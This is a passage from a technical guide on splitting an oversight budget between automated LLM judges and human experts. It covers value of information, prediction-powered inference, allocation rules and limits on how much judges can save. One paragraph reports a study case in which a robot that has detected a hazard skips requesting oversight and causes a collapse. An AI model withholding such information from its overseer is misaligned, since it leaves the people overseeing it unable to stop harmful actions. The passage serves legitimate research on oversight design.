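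With these prices, the medical example has a surprising result. Physicians would overturn 31% of the judge's fails, so an answer it fails has a 69% chance of being bad, and only 2.7% of its passes. Yet the passes are the ones worth sending to them. For 1,000 answers, the costs are:

| Policy | Losses from wrong decisions | Cost of ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
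| Physicians read the judge's fails | $20,000 | $5,300 | $25,300 |
| Follow the judge | $24,000 | $100 | $24,100 |
| Physicians read everything | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Physicians read the judge's passes | $4,000 | $14,900 | $18,900 |

Sending the fails to physicians is worse than following the judge alone. It spends $5,200 to rescue 80 good answers, which are worth $4,000.

The table also shows the value of the judge's own scores. With no physicians available, the judge cuts losses from $40,000 to $24,000, or $16 a score. With physicians available, it cuts the total from $20,000 to $18,800 before its own fee, or $1.20 a score, which is still twelve times what a score costs. Adding more judges could lower *p* for the answers they all pass, though by less if they make the same mistakes.

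### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. An overseer who follows the expert's verdict passes a tenth of the bad answers and blocks a tenth of the good ones, losing 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) dollars on average. Subtracting this loss from the value of a perfect expert leaves 905*p* − 5 when *p* is below 4.8% and 45 − 145*p* when it is above. This expert is therefore worth at least $20 only when *p* is between 2.8% and 17%, while a perfect expert is worth that much when *p* is between 2% and 60%.

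The range narrows mostly at the top. At *p* = 50%, this expert is worth nothing, because no verdict could change the decision. Even if the expert approves the answer, the chance that it is bad falls only from 50% to 10%, which is still above 4.8%, so the overseer should block it anyway. The expert is also worth nothing at any other *p* above 31%.

In this example, an expert who wrongly fails a tenth of the good answers but never misses a bad one is worth buying up to 56%, compared with only 20% for an expert who misses a tenth of the bad answers but never fails a good one. An overseer paying for more careful reading should therefore pay to reduce the misses.

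The answers the medical judge passes fall just outside the new range. At 2.7%, the imperfect expert is worth about $19.50, slightly less than the fee, even if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

### A release decision

The same reasoning applies to a study that informs one large decision. A developer is choosing between its current model and a new version. The developer estimates from judge scores and past releases that the new version is 1 point better, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which leaves a 31% chance that it is worse. Each point is worth $50,000 over the version's life, and switching costs nothing. For $6,000, the developer can buy 300 expert labels, which would measure the advantage with a standard error of 2 points.

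Without the labels, the developer should release the new version, because its expected advantage is positive. The labels have value only if they might reverse that decision. The developer's belief and the measurement are equally uncertain, so the updated estimate weights them equally. If the experts measure an advantage of *x*, that estimate is (1 + *x*)/2, which is negative only when *x* is below −1, so a measured advantage of −0.5 should not stop the release. A conventional significance test would require a measured advantage of about 3.9 points before calling the new version better.

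To value the study in advance, the developer needs to know how far the updated estimate is likely to move. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the spread of possible updated estimates the "preposterous distribution", a pun on "preposterior", their term for analysis done before the evidence arrives. Its mean is the current estimate, *m* = 1, because a developer who already expected the study to push the estimate in one direction should have moved it there already. Its standard deviation is

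*s* = σ² / √(σ² + τ²) = 4 / √8 = 1.41

where σ is the standard deviation of the developer's belief and τ is the standard error of the study. A useless study would give *s* = 0, and a perfect one would give *s* = σ.

Write the updated estimate as *m* − *sz*, where *z* follows the standard normal distribution. The estimate is negative when *z* exceeds *d* = *m*/*s*, and reversing the decision then avoids an expected loss of *s*(*z* − *d*). Averaging that over all values of *z*, with zero gain whenever *z* is below *d*, gives the normal-loss formula:

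EVSI = *s* × [φ(*d*) − *d* × (1 − Φ(*d*))]

Here φ(*d*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *d*, and 1 − Φ(*d*) is the area under the curve beyond it. In this example *d* is 0.71, the height is 0.311 and the area is 0.240, so

EVSI = 1.41 × (0.311 − 0.71 × 0.240) = 0.20 points

The study has a 24% chance of reversing the decision, and a reversal avoids an average loss of 0.83 points. Perfect information would have *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, for a value of 0.40 points. The study is therefore worth about $10,000, and perfect information about $20,000. After paying for the labels, the developer gains about $4,000 on average from the study.

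The value of the study depends heavily on what the developer believed beforehand. The same 300 labels would have been worth about $28,000 if the developer had expected no difference between the versions, but $49 if it had expected the new version to be 4 points better, because almost no plausible result would then have stopped the release.

### How many labels to buy

The formula also gives the value of larger or smaller studies, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

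| Expert labels | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 | $200 | −$186 |
| 25 | $390 | $500 | −$110 |
| 50 | $1,640 | $1,000 | $640 |
| 100 | $4,170 | $2,000 | $2,170 |
| 300 | $9,980 | $6,000 | $3,980 |
| 600 | $13,500 | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | $15,530 | $20,000 | −$4,470 |

The best size is about 280 labels, but any size from 200 to 350 comes within about $300 of the best net gain. The value of perfect information rules out more than about 990 labels, and Raiffa and Schlaifer show how to tighten such a ceiling. If 300 labels leave $9,800 of avoidable loss, spending more than another $9,800 can't be worthwhile, which lowers the ceiling to about 790 labels. A fixed cost, such as recruiting and training the physicians, doesn't change the best size, but if it exceeds $4,000, the developer should not run the study.

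The top of the table shows how buying labels one at a time can go wrong. Ten labels have a standard error of about 11 points, so the new version would have to do 30 points worse on them to reverse the decision. They are worth $14 and cost $200. A developer who asks only whether the next few labels will pay for themselves never starts, and forgoes the $4,000. Using the *knowledge gradient*, a rule for choosing which candidate to test next, can lead to the same mistake because it also values labels one step at a time.

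Economists call this a failure of diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces the observation to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz and shows that it depends on how one measures the amount of information. Returns diminish throughout on one natural measure, but this doesn't much help an overseer whose experts charge by the label. A forum discussion, *What's the value of information*, considers a seller who offers one number from a sheet and may offer more later. A number that is useless alone can be worth buying if later numbers might make it useful. The practical approach is to compare whole studies, as in the table, and to stop partway if the result becomes clear early.

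### Objections to pricing information

The calculation often needs only a rough estimate of what a bad medical answer costs, which is hard to know precisely. If the cost is between $500 and $5,000, the lowest chance of a bad answer that justifies buying a perfect expert's verdict falls from 4% at $500 to 0.4% at $5,000, while the highest stays at 60%. An answer with a 4% to 60% chance of being bad is therefore worth checking wherever the cost falls in that range. In the release example, the 300 labels are worth buying as long as a point is worth at least $30,000.

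The common unit can be something other than money, such as cures. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who expects a new drug to cure about 45% of patients, while the old one cures 50%. Trying the new drug on 50 more patients would lose about two cures on average, but it might show that the new drug is better. They value that information at about 0.02 cures per future patient, so the trial is worth running if the choice of drug will affect more than about 110 patients. They treat side effects the same way, by asking how much higher the cure rate would have to be to make up for them. All these calculations assume that a loss ten times as large is ten times as bad, which is reasonable for a $1,000 mistake but not for one that could close the company.

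Misjudging how often answers are bad does more damage than using a rough price. Suppose the judge's scores imply a 1% chance that an answer is bad, but the true rate for such answers is 5%. The overseer passes these answers unread and loses an average of $50 on each, when a perfect expert would have prevented the loss for $20. Uncertainty about the rate is less of a problem. In the 200-answer pilot, the judge would pass about 148 answers, of which about four would be bad. The 95% interval for the true share runs from roughly 0.7% to 7%, which includes the 2% threshold. But expected losses rise in proportion to *p*, so a decision about one answer depends only on the overseer's average estimate of *p*.

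A sensible estimate can still mislead the overseer if it ignores why a case has come up for review. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket, but the operator can't see the readings and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. On that estimate, the retrieval is worth 49 on average, so she would allow it. By the same arithmetic as before, learning the truth would be worth 252 to her.

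The robot can request oversight at a cost of 100, but it predicts that the operator will act on her 30% estimate that the shelf is unsafe even if it asks. It therefore doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, a request would raise her estimate to 100% and she would stop the retrieval. Tong finds that repeated rounds can correct this, as the operator learns from accidents or from the robot's pattern of requests. With an automated judge, the overseer can avoid the problem from the start by using the pilot to estimate the share of bad answers among those the judge flags, instead of among all answers.

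Delay is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear on the experts' invoice. Suppose the new version will be in use for 50 weeks, so each point is worth $1,000 a week. Each week spent waiting for labels loses an expected $1,000 of improvement and reduces what the study's findings can save by about $200. The $4,000 net gain is gone after a little over three weeks. If the developer can release the new version now and withdraw it later, each week of waiting loses only the $200, and the study can take months. But releasing first is a poor way to save time if the new version might do irreversible harm.

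### The case for a fixed quota

Many overseers prefer to skip these estimates and have experts review a fixed share of outputs, such as a random 10%. With the medical figures, this works fairly well. Each random review by a perfect expert costs $20 and removes an average expected loss of $24, so 100 reviews gain about $400. Spending the same money on reviewing answers that the judge has passed would gain about $700.

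The missing $300 buys some protection against manipulation. In the release example, a team eager to ship could reduce the calculated value of the expert study from $10,000 to $49 by claiming to expect a 4-point advantage instead of 1 point. Under a quota, the team has no such number to adjust. Random review also continues when the overseer is wrongly confident. Under the single-case rule, if the estimated share of bad answers among those the judge passes falls below 2%, all review of those answers ends, and the overseer can no longer find out whether the estimate is wrong.

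A fuller calculation would also count what the overseer learns from a label on one answer about the answers still to come. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that 1% of the answers the judge passes are bad, and a 10% chance that 5% are. The average is 1.4%, so a perfect expert's verdict on one answer is worth $14, less than the $20 it costs. But suppose the judge is going to pass another 10,000 answers. If 5% are bad, reviewing all of them would save a net $30 an answer, or $300,000. A 10% chance of saving that much makes it worth up to $30,000 to find out which figure is right. A random sample of 200 would contain about two bad answers if the lower figure is right and about ten if the higher one is. Reviewing the sample would cost $4,000, of which the overseer would expect to recover $2,800 by catching bad answers.

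Value-of-information theory can justify a quota of random expert reviews and suggest how large it should be. In this case it supports a few hundred, with further spending aimed at the answers where an expert's verdict is most likely to be worth its price. The overseer should set the quota before any release depends on it, while nobody yet has a reason to argue for a smaller one.

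## Splitting a budget to measure how well a model performs

A quota of random expert reviews can also help the overseer measure a model's average performance. In the medical example, splitting $10,000 well between physicians and the judge gives a typical error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for physicians alone and about 6 for the judge alone.

### The corrected estimate

Suppose the judge has scored *N* answers and physicians have labelled a random *n* of them. The *corrected estimate* adds the average residual on the labelled answers to the judge's overall average:

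corrected estimate = average of G over all *N* + average of (H − G) over the *n*

Suppose the judge passes 74.3% of 7,000 answers. Physicians rate 465 of the 7,000 and pass 372 (80.0%), while the judge passes 341 of the same 465 (73.3%). The average residual, physician minus judge, is 6.7 points, and adding it to 74.3% gives a corrected estimate of 81.0%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, however large it is.

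The same calculation can start from the physicians' 80.0%. The judge passed a slightly smaller share of the labelled answers than of all the answers, which suggests that the labelled ones happened to be a little worse than average. The corrected estimate compensates by adding the full 1-point difference.

The whole difference is too much. An answer that the judge passes is 67 points more likely to be good than one it fails (97% against 31%), so a 1-point difference in the judge's pass rate goes with a difference of only 0.67 points in the physicians'. The *tuned estimate* scales the adjustment by a weight, λ:

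tuned estimate = average of H over the *n* + λ × (average of G over all *N* − average of G over the *n*)

With λ = 1 this is the corrected estimate again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased result, because the two averages of G have the same expected value. The weight with the smallest variance is the slope of the straight line that best predicts H from G:

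λ = Cov(H, G) / Var(G)

where the covariance, Cov, is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Here λ is 0.67 and the tuned estimate is 80.6%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors named the corrected estimate *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023, and a follow-up paper the same year called the tuned version PPI++. In many published formulas, *N* is the number of unlabelled cases only, which changes λ slightly but gives the same estimate.

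To find the variance, write each expert label as H = *a* + λG + *e*, where *a* is a constant and *e* is the part of the label that the judge's score doesn't predict. The predictable part accounts for a share ρ² of the variance of H, and *e* accounts for the rest. Substituting this into the tuned estimate leaves *a*, plus λ times the average of G over all *N* cases, plus the average of *e* over the *n* labelled ones. The two averages are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

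variance = Var(H) × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*]

Judge scores therefore reduce only the second term. Once *N* is large, almost all the remaining error comes from what the judge can't predict, and only more expert labels will reduce it.

### The same estimate in older fields

People who run simulations call this a *control variate*. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they also track a related quantity whose true average they know. If the related quantity comes out too high in a run, they lower their estimate of the first. The judge's true average score is unknown, but a large number of cheap scores gives a close estimate of it.

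Survey statisticians derived the same formulas for surveys where they had some information on everybody but interviews with only a few. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that the corrected estimate is identical to the survey "difference estimator" and the tuned one to the "generalized regression estimator", which dates from 1976. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the design as two-stage sampling, in which the judge rates everything at the first stage and experts rate a subsample at the second. Because the overseer picks the subsample, they know exactly how likely each case is to get an expert label, whereas analysts have to estimate this probability in most problems with missing data.

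The engineering version is *multi-fidelity Monte Carlo*, a way of combining sources that Peherstorfer and colleagues class as fusion. The fast model runs on every input the accurate one gets, plus many more. *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (Liang, 2026) gives the best number of runs for any chain of models. For two models, this is the rule derived below.

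Researchers applied this idea to language evaluation before good automated judges existed. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang corrected the automatic text metrics of 2018 in essentially this way and improved data efficiency by only about 10% (recounted in Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*). Those metrics mostly counted overlapping words. The clinical and legal judges described earlier, with ρ² between about 0.4 and 0.7, can improve data efficiency much more.

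### The square-root rule

An expert label costs *c*<sub>H</sub> and a judge score costs *c*<sub>G</sub>. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either source reduces the variance by the same amount, since otherwise moving a dollar across would help. One more label reduces the first term by about (1 − ρ²)/*n*², and one more score reduces the second by about ρ²/*N*². Dividing each by its price and setting them equal gives

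*n*/*N* = √(cost ratio × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

In the medical example, the cost ratio is 0.005 and ρ² is 0.53, so physicians should label about 6.6% of the answers that the judge scores. With $10,000:

| | Physician labels | Judge scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 500 | 0 | 1.79 points |
| Best split | 465 | 7,000 | 1.32 points |

Physicians still get 93% of the money. The overseer gives up 35 labels, spends the $700 on the judge, and ends up with the precision of about 924 physician labels. Put the other way round, the best split matches any physicians-only study for 54% of its price. The general formula for that percentage is

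relative cost = (√(1 − ρ²) + √(cost ratio × ρ²))²

The next table applies it to a free judge, the $0.10 judge, and one that costs $1 because it reasons for longer or looks things up. Costs in the table are relative to buying the same precision from physicians at $20 a label.

| ρ² | Free judge | $0.10 judge | $1 judge | Share labelled with the $0.10 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 81% | 96% | 12% |
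| 0.50 | 50% | 57% | 75% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 31% | 48% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 15% | 28% | 2% |

The labelled share falls only with the square root of the price of judging, so a judge ten times cheaper cuts the share by a factor of about three. The share is larger when the two sources are closer in price. Landesberg and Narayan, whose costly source was only 16 times the price of the cheap one, found that about 17% of prompts needed costly labels rather than 5%.

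A judge is worth paying for only if ρ² exceeds 4*c*/(1 + *c*)², where *c* is the cost ratio. This threshold, which comes from setting the relative cost to 100%, is 2% for the $0.10 judge and 18% for the $1 judge.

Splitting a fixed budget based on a wrong estimate of ρ² adds little to the standard error. An overseer who wrongly believed ρ² was 0.25 would buy 480 labels and 3,900 scores, and one who believed it was 0.8 would buy 438 labels and 12,400 scores. Both would get a standard error of 1.33 points instead of 1.32. A rough pilot is therefore good enough for dividing a fixed budget, but less adequate for deciding how large the budget should be. If the overseer spends $5,400 expecting to match the precision of 500 physician labels, and ρ² is really 0.25, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 1.8.

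There may also be too few cases to judge. A test set of 1,000 questions allows only 1,000 independent scores. The rest of the $10,000 then buys 495 labels, which gives a standard error of 1.54 points. Asking the model each question several times helps less than adding new questions, because answers to the same question tend to be similar in quality.

### Two judges at different prices

An overseer can use the $0.10 judge and a $1 judge together. Suppose the $1 judge has a ρ² of 0.70. Using either judge without the other, equal precision costs 54% of the physicians-only price, so the $1 judge's better accuracy roughly offsets its higher price. Liang's formula combines them in a chain. The cheap judge scores the most cases, the $1 judge scores some of those, and physicians label a few of the cases that both have scored. For $10,000, the best allocation is about 7,500 cheap scores, 1,300 expensive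 ones and 396 labels, which gives a standard error of 1.24 points. Equal precision then costs 48% of the physicians-only price.

Adding a source does not always help. Liang's formula requires each cheaper source to explain more additional variance per dollar than the source above it in the chain, and the overseer should leave out any that doesn't. Liang also addresses very small budgets, where rounding down the ideal numbers of runs can leave no accurate runs.

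Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, replace the chain with a method that lets the overseer send any case to any combination of raters. It uses the variances and correlations of all the raters, including the correlations between judges, to find how many cases to send to each combination and how to weight the results so that the error is smallest. It also works when the resources needed for a combination are not the sum of those needed for each rater. If waiting time is the scarce resource, for instance, running three judges in parallel takes no longer than running the slowest. In their experiments, the best mixture relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as it grew.

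They prove that, given only these variances and correlations, no method can guarantee a smaller error from the same budget. In practice the overseer has to estimate them, either from an initial batch of cases that every rater evaluates or from an older, similar dataset.

### When to ignore the judge

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best labelling rate for the untuned estimate. Write MSE for the average of (H − G)², which for pass/fail ratings is simply the share of cases on which the judge and the expert disagree. The overseer should label a random share

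rate = √(cost ratio × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE))

of the cases, provided that MSE is less than Var(H) × *c*<sub>H</sub>/(*c*<sub>H</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>). Otherwise the rate is 100%, which amounts to ignoring the judge.

For the current medical model, MSE is 0.10 and Var(H) is 0.16. The formula gives a rate of 9%, and the standard error on a $10,000 budget is 1.49 points. This is better than using physicians alone but worse than the tuned estimate's 1.32.

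If the model improves until physicians pass 95% of its answers, Var(H) falls to 0.0475, but the judge still disagrees with the physicians on 10% of answers. The condition fails because subtracting the judge's raw verdicts from the physicians' labels adds more noise than it removes, so the overseer should drop the judge. With this judge, the untuned estimate stops being useful once the model's pass rate reaches about 89%.

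The tuned estimate still gains a little, because tuning lowers the weight λ from 0.67 to 0.32. The judge's verdicts still carry some information, since physicians pass 99% of the answers it passes and 68% of those it fails. With $10,000, the best split is about 480 labels and 3,900 scores, which gives a standard error of 0.88 points, compared with 0.97 for physicians alone. Achieving the same precision as physicians alone costs 81% as much, up from 54%. The overseer must re-estimate λ, because keeping it at 0.67 would make the estimate slightly worse than using the labels alone.

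The tuning step that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in an appendix would barely help this judge. It rescales the raw verdicts without first subtracting their averages, so the best weight is 0.99 and almost nothing changes. Recalibrating the judge does help, and Angelopoulos and colleagues did so in their own experiments. If the overseer replaces each verdict with the share of answers with that verdict that physicians pass, MSE drops to (1 − ρ²) × Var(H), and the paper's formula becomes the square-root rule.

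Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena. A small Gemma model was the cheap judge, and the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the expert. Their most elaborate method, which uses the expensive judge more often on difficult cases, reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive judge alone. Using the expensive judge at a fixed rate did nearly as well on this dataset. Both judges came from Google, and the researchers had trained the small one to imitate the large one, so the savings would probably be smaller with human experts. The fixed rate also beat expensive labels alone on a question-answering dataset with human ratings.

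A better model can cost less to measure even when ρ² falls. Labels vary less when nearly every answer passes, so a standard error of 1.32 points costs about $4,400 for the improved model, compared with $10,000 for the current one. But that error is about a quarter of the improved model's 5% failure rate. Estimating the failure rate to within a tenth of its value takes far more labels, and with a lower ρ², the judge's scores do less to reduce the number needed.

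### Why judges rarely replace more than half the labels

Even with unlimited free judge scores, the variance of the tuned estimate can't fall below (1 − ρ²) × Var(H)/*n*. Each expert label is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge, or 2.1 in the medical example. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail ratings, no unbiased estimate built from the same labels and verdicts has a smaller variance. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, and it covers any method that uses only the ratings and not the content of the cases.

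The main result concerns models at the frontier, where the judge may be no better than the model it is judging. Let *b* be the share of cases on which the model succeeds. If the judge agrees with the truth on at least half the cases but no more than a share *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge's scores can at most double the value of the expert labels, no matter how many scores the overseer buys.

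The reasoning is easiest to follow if we suppose that the judge gives each answer an accurate probability *r* of being good.

- The variance left for the expert to resolve on that answer is *r*(1 − *r*).
- If the judge had to turn its probability into a verdict by passing the answer with probability *r*, it would be wrong with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Averaged over all answers, the leftover variance is therefore half the judge's error rate.
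- A judge that errs at least as often as the model has an error rate of at least 1 − *b*, so it leaves a variance of at least (1 − *b*)/2.
- The total variance of the labels is *b*(1 − *b*). The leftover share, 1 − ρ², is therefore at least 1/(2*b*), which is always at least one half.

Dorner and colleagues show that plain pass/fail verdicts meet the same condition once the overseer converts them into probabilities.

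The limit is a best case, which a judge gets close to by catching every bad answer and wrongly failing an equal number of good ones. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, such a judge has a ρ² of 0.47. The medical judge misses some bad answers and also fails some good ones. Its ρ² for the 95% model is 0.25, so its scores can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.3.

A judge is much less useful when it shares the model's mistakes. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a judge might answer 90% correctly, while the model answers those and another 5% correctly. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer, so it passes every wrong answer and fails only correct ones. It passes exactly 95% of the answers, which matches the model's true accuracy, so it has no bias, and its verdicts are right 90% of the time. Yet its ρ² is about 0.003,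 so its scores are almost useless for correcting anything. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for judges and models related in this way, using the judge's scores can never be equivalent to having more than 1.125 times as many labels.

Untuned estimates do even worse at the frontier. When a judge's accuracy is no higher than the model's success rate *b*, its error rate is at least 1 − *b*, which exceeds the variance of the labels, *b*(1 − *b*). This violates the condition of Angelopoulos and colleagues, so the overseer should always ignore such a judge's raw verdicts.

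#### Tests on benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the greatest possible saving on several benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they marked each model's answers against a judge's answers instead of the official ones. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B took turns as judge. Using a judge raised the value of a label to less than double, and often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot replies that human experts had also compared. The value of a label came close to double for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below double even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

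Llama 3.1 405B, acting as judge, could also express doubt by giving the probability it assigned to each answer. This always helped, but the factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects changed little. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject.

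Another test in the same paper suggests that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of MMLU questions, but using its answers to grade the ten best models badly scrambled their ranking. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, kept the ranking almost intact. Random errors affect all models alike, while a real judge tends to get the same questions wrong as the models it resembles.

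#### Where the limit does not apply

The theorem compares the judge's skill at judging with the model's skill at the task, and judging is often easier. A judge with a detailed rubric might correctly classify 97% of good answers and 97% of bad ones, while the model passes only 60% of the time. The judge's ρ² would then be 0.88, and one expert label could be as informative as eight without the judge. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. When the model passes 97% of the time, the same judge has a ρ² of 0.47, and the factor falls to 1.9.

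A stronger judge, whose error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, raises the limit from 2 to 2/ε. The medical judge errs half as often as the current model, so its limit is 4, although its actual factor is only 2.1. A developer testing a small model can therefore save a lot by judging it with a large one. A developer testing its own best model has no stronger general model to use, but it might train a specialised judge if it has plenty of labelled examples.

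### Planning a study

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn the variance formula into sample sizes in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their rule of thumb is that a predictor reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², so a ρ² of 0.5 saves half. For pass/fail ratings, an overseer can calculate ρ² in advance from the pass rate and the judge's true and false positive rates. Using physician labels alone, the overseer would need about 1,400 of them, costing $27,900, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the medical model's pass rate differs by 3 points from a fixed benchmark. The best split gives the same chance with about 700 labels and 10,600 judge scores, for $15,100.

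Chen and colleagues tried their formulas on three biomedical datasets. The first study compared the proportions of two kinds of pancreas cell. A good predictor had a ρ² of 0.98, but the planned number of labels fell only from 785 to 306, because just 500 unlabelled cells were available. Even with a perfect predictor, the study would need 785 cells in total. For blood pressure, ρ² was 0.22 to 0.26, and the planned number of labels fell from 187 to between 142 and 149.

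The third study, on melanoma, has the most bearing on safety. Only 1.8% of the skin images showed melanoma. The best model ranked a melanoma above a harmless mark 83% of the time, but its ρ² was below 0.05. With 10,000 unlabelled images, the planned number of labels fell from 1,334 to 1,296. An overseer measuring how often a model does something rare and dangerous should expect similarly little help from a judge of that quality, unless experts focus on the suspicious cases.

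In simulations with 50 labels, Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of adding unlabelled cases rose quickly, then levelled off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled cases per labelled case. The best split in the medical example has 15 judge scores per label.

Kim starts from the number of expert labels that a study would need without a judge and looks for cheaper combinations of labels and judge scores that work as well. If that number is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 labels with 2,000 judge scores are enough, and so are 100 labels with 400 scores. At the medical prices, these cost $1,500 and $2,040, against $4,000 for physicians alone. The study always needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 labels. Kim also objects to the common practice of using expert labels to show that the judge agrees well enough and then leaving them out of the final result, because they could have been used to correct the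 judge's scores.

Correcting a judge's scores is worthwhile even when agreement looks excellent. In simulations of pass/fail ratings, Arawjo found that ordinary statistical tests on the raw scores of a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### When there are only a few labels

The formulas above assume that the overseer knows λ, but in practice λ is usually calculated from the same labels as the estimate. Papers on PPI++ claimed that tuning would never do worse than using the labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only when there are many labels. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50, so it rules out only poor judges. Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ²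 below 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, well above both thresholds.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate performance slightly biases the estimate and tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow, because the overseer has picked the weight that makes these particular labels look most consistent. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy called *cross-fitting*, in which the overseer splits the labels into halves, calculates λ on each half, applies it to the other, and averages the two results. This removes the bias but makes λ noisier, so with 20 labels the correlation now has to exceed 0.35. The overseer can avoid the problem by taking λ from a recent pilot on the same model, if one is available.

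Arawjo's software does not correct a judge's scores when there are fewer than 15 expert labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition. Chen and colleagues found their planning formulas least reliable below about 25 labels. A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4% chance of agreeing with the expert on all 30 labels, and the correction would then use an error rate of zero. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one answer that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them in the results.

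The overseer should also keep the labels used for correction separate from those used to improve the judge. If the overseer rewrites the judge's instructions after reading its disagreements with the experts, and then corrects with the same labels, the residuals will be smaller than those on new cases. Setting aside 50 of 465 labels to improve the judge raises the standard error only from 1.32 to about 1.39 points. With 30 labels, the overseer can't spare any and should either leave the judge's instructions alone or buy more labels.

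## Choosing which cases the experts see

In the medical example, the best split of $10,000 pays for about 465 physician labels, spread evenly over everything the judge scores. Most of those labels confirm the judge's verdict. Physicians agree with 97% of the judge's passes but only 69% of its fails, so a label on a fail is far more likely to reveal an error. An overseer who knows where the judge tends to err can buy more labels there and fewer elsewhere.

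### More labels where the residuals vary more

The statistician Jerzy Neyman solved this problem for surveys in 1934. Divide the cases into groups. Suppose one group makes up a share *W* of all cases, its residuals have a standard deviation of σ, and experts label *n* of its cases. Uncertainty about the group's average residual then adds *W*²σ²/*n* to the variance of the corrected estimate, and one more label lowers that by about *W*²σ²/*n*². At the best allocation this gain is the same in every group, since otherwise moving a label would help. It follows that

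labels in a group ∝ *W* × σ

This is *Neyman allocation*. If label prices differ between groups, the number of labels for each group is also divided by the square root of their price, so a group whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many as an otherwise similar group.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, give an example with two equally important tasks. The residual variance is 4 on the hard task and 1 on the easy one, and each task already has ten labels. Another label would lower the variance of the estimate by about 4/100 on the hard task and 1/100 on the easy one, so it should go to the hard task. The gains become equal once the hard task has twice as many labels as the easy one, even though its residual variance is four times as large.

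### A separate chance for every case

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) applies the same idea to individual cases. Each case has its own probability of being labeled by an expert, which is higher when the model's prediction is less certain. Angelopoulos and colleagues added prices to the rule, so it also determines how many labels to buy.

Let *u* be the judge's expected squared error on a case. For pass/fail ratings, that is the chance that the expert disagrees with the judge. Let π be the chance that the overseer buys an expert label for the case. Each case then contributes

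G + (H − G)/π if an expert labels it, and G if not

and the estimate is the average contribution. The correction happens with probability π, so on average it equals π × (H − G)/π, which is H − G. A labelled case with a 5% chance of selection stands in for 20 similar cases. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the overseer's guess at *u*, provided that every case has some chance of selection and the overseer uses the true chances as weights.

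A poor guess does affect the variance. If the judge scores *N* cases,

variance = [Var(H) − average of *u* + average of *u*/π] / *N*

Raising π slightly costs the same on any case, but it lowers *u*/π by an amount proportional to *u*/π². Setting that equal across cases makes π proportional to the square root of *u*:

π = γ√*u*, capped at 1

As long as no case reaches the cap, γ is the square root of the cost ratio divided by (Var(H) − average of *u*). If *u* is the same everywhere, this becomes the fixed labelling rate from the previous section.

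### Easy and hard answers

Suppose the medical judge's 10% error rate hides two kinds of question. On the easy 80% it disagrees with physicians 2.5% of the time, and on the hard 20% it disagrees 40% of the time. With $10,000, the rule gives:

| | Easy answers | Hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that physicians disagree (*u*) | 2.5% | 40% |
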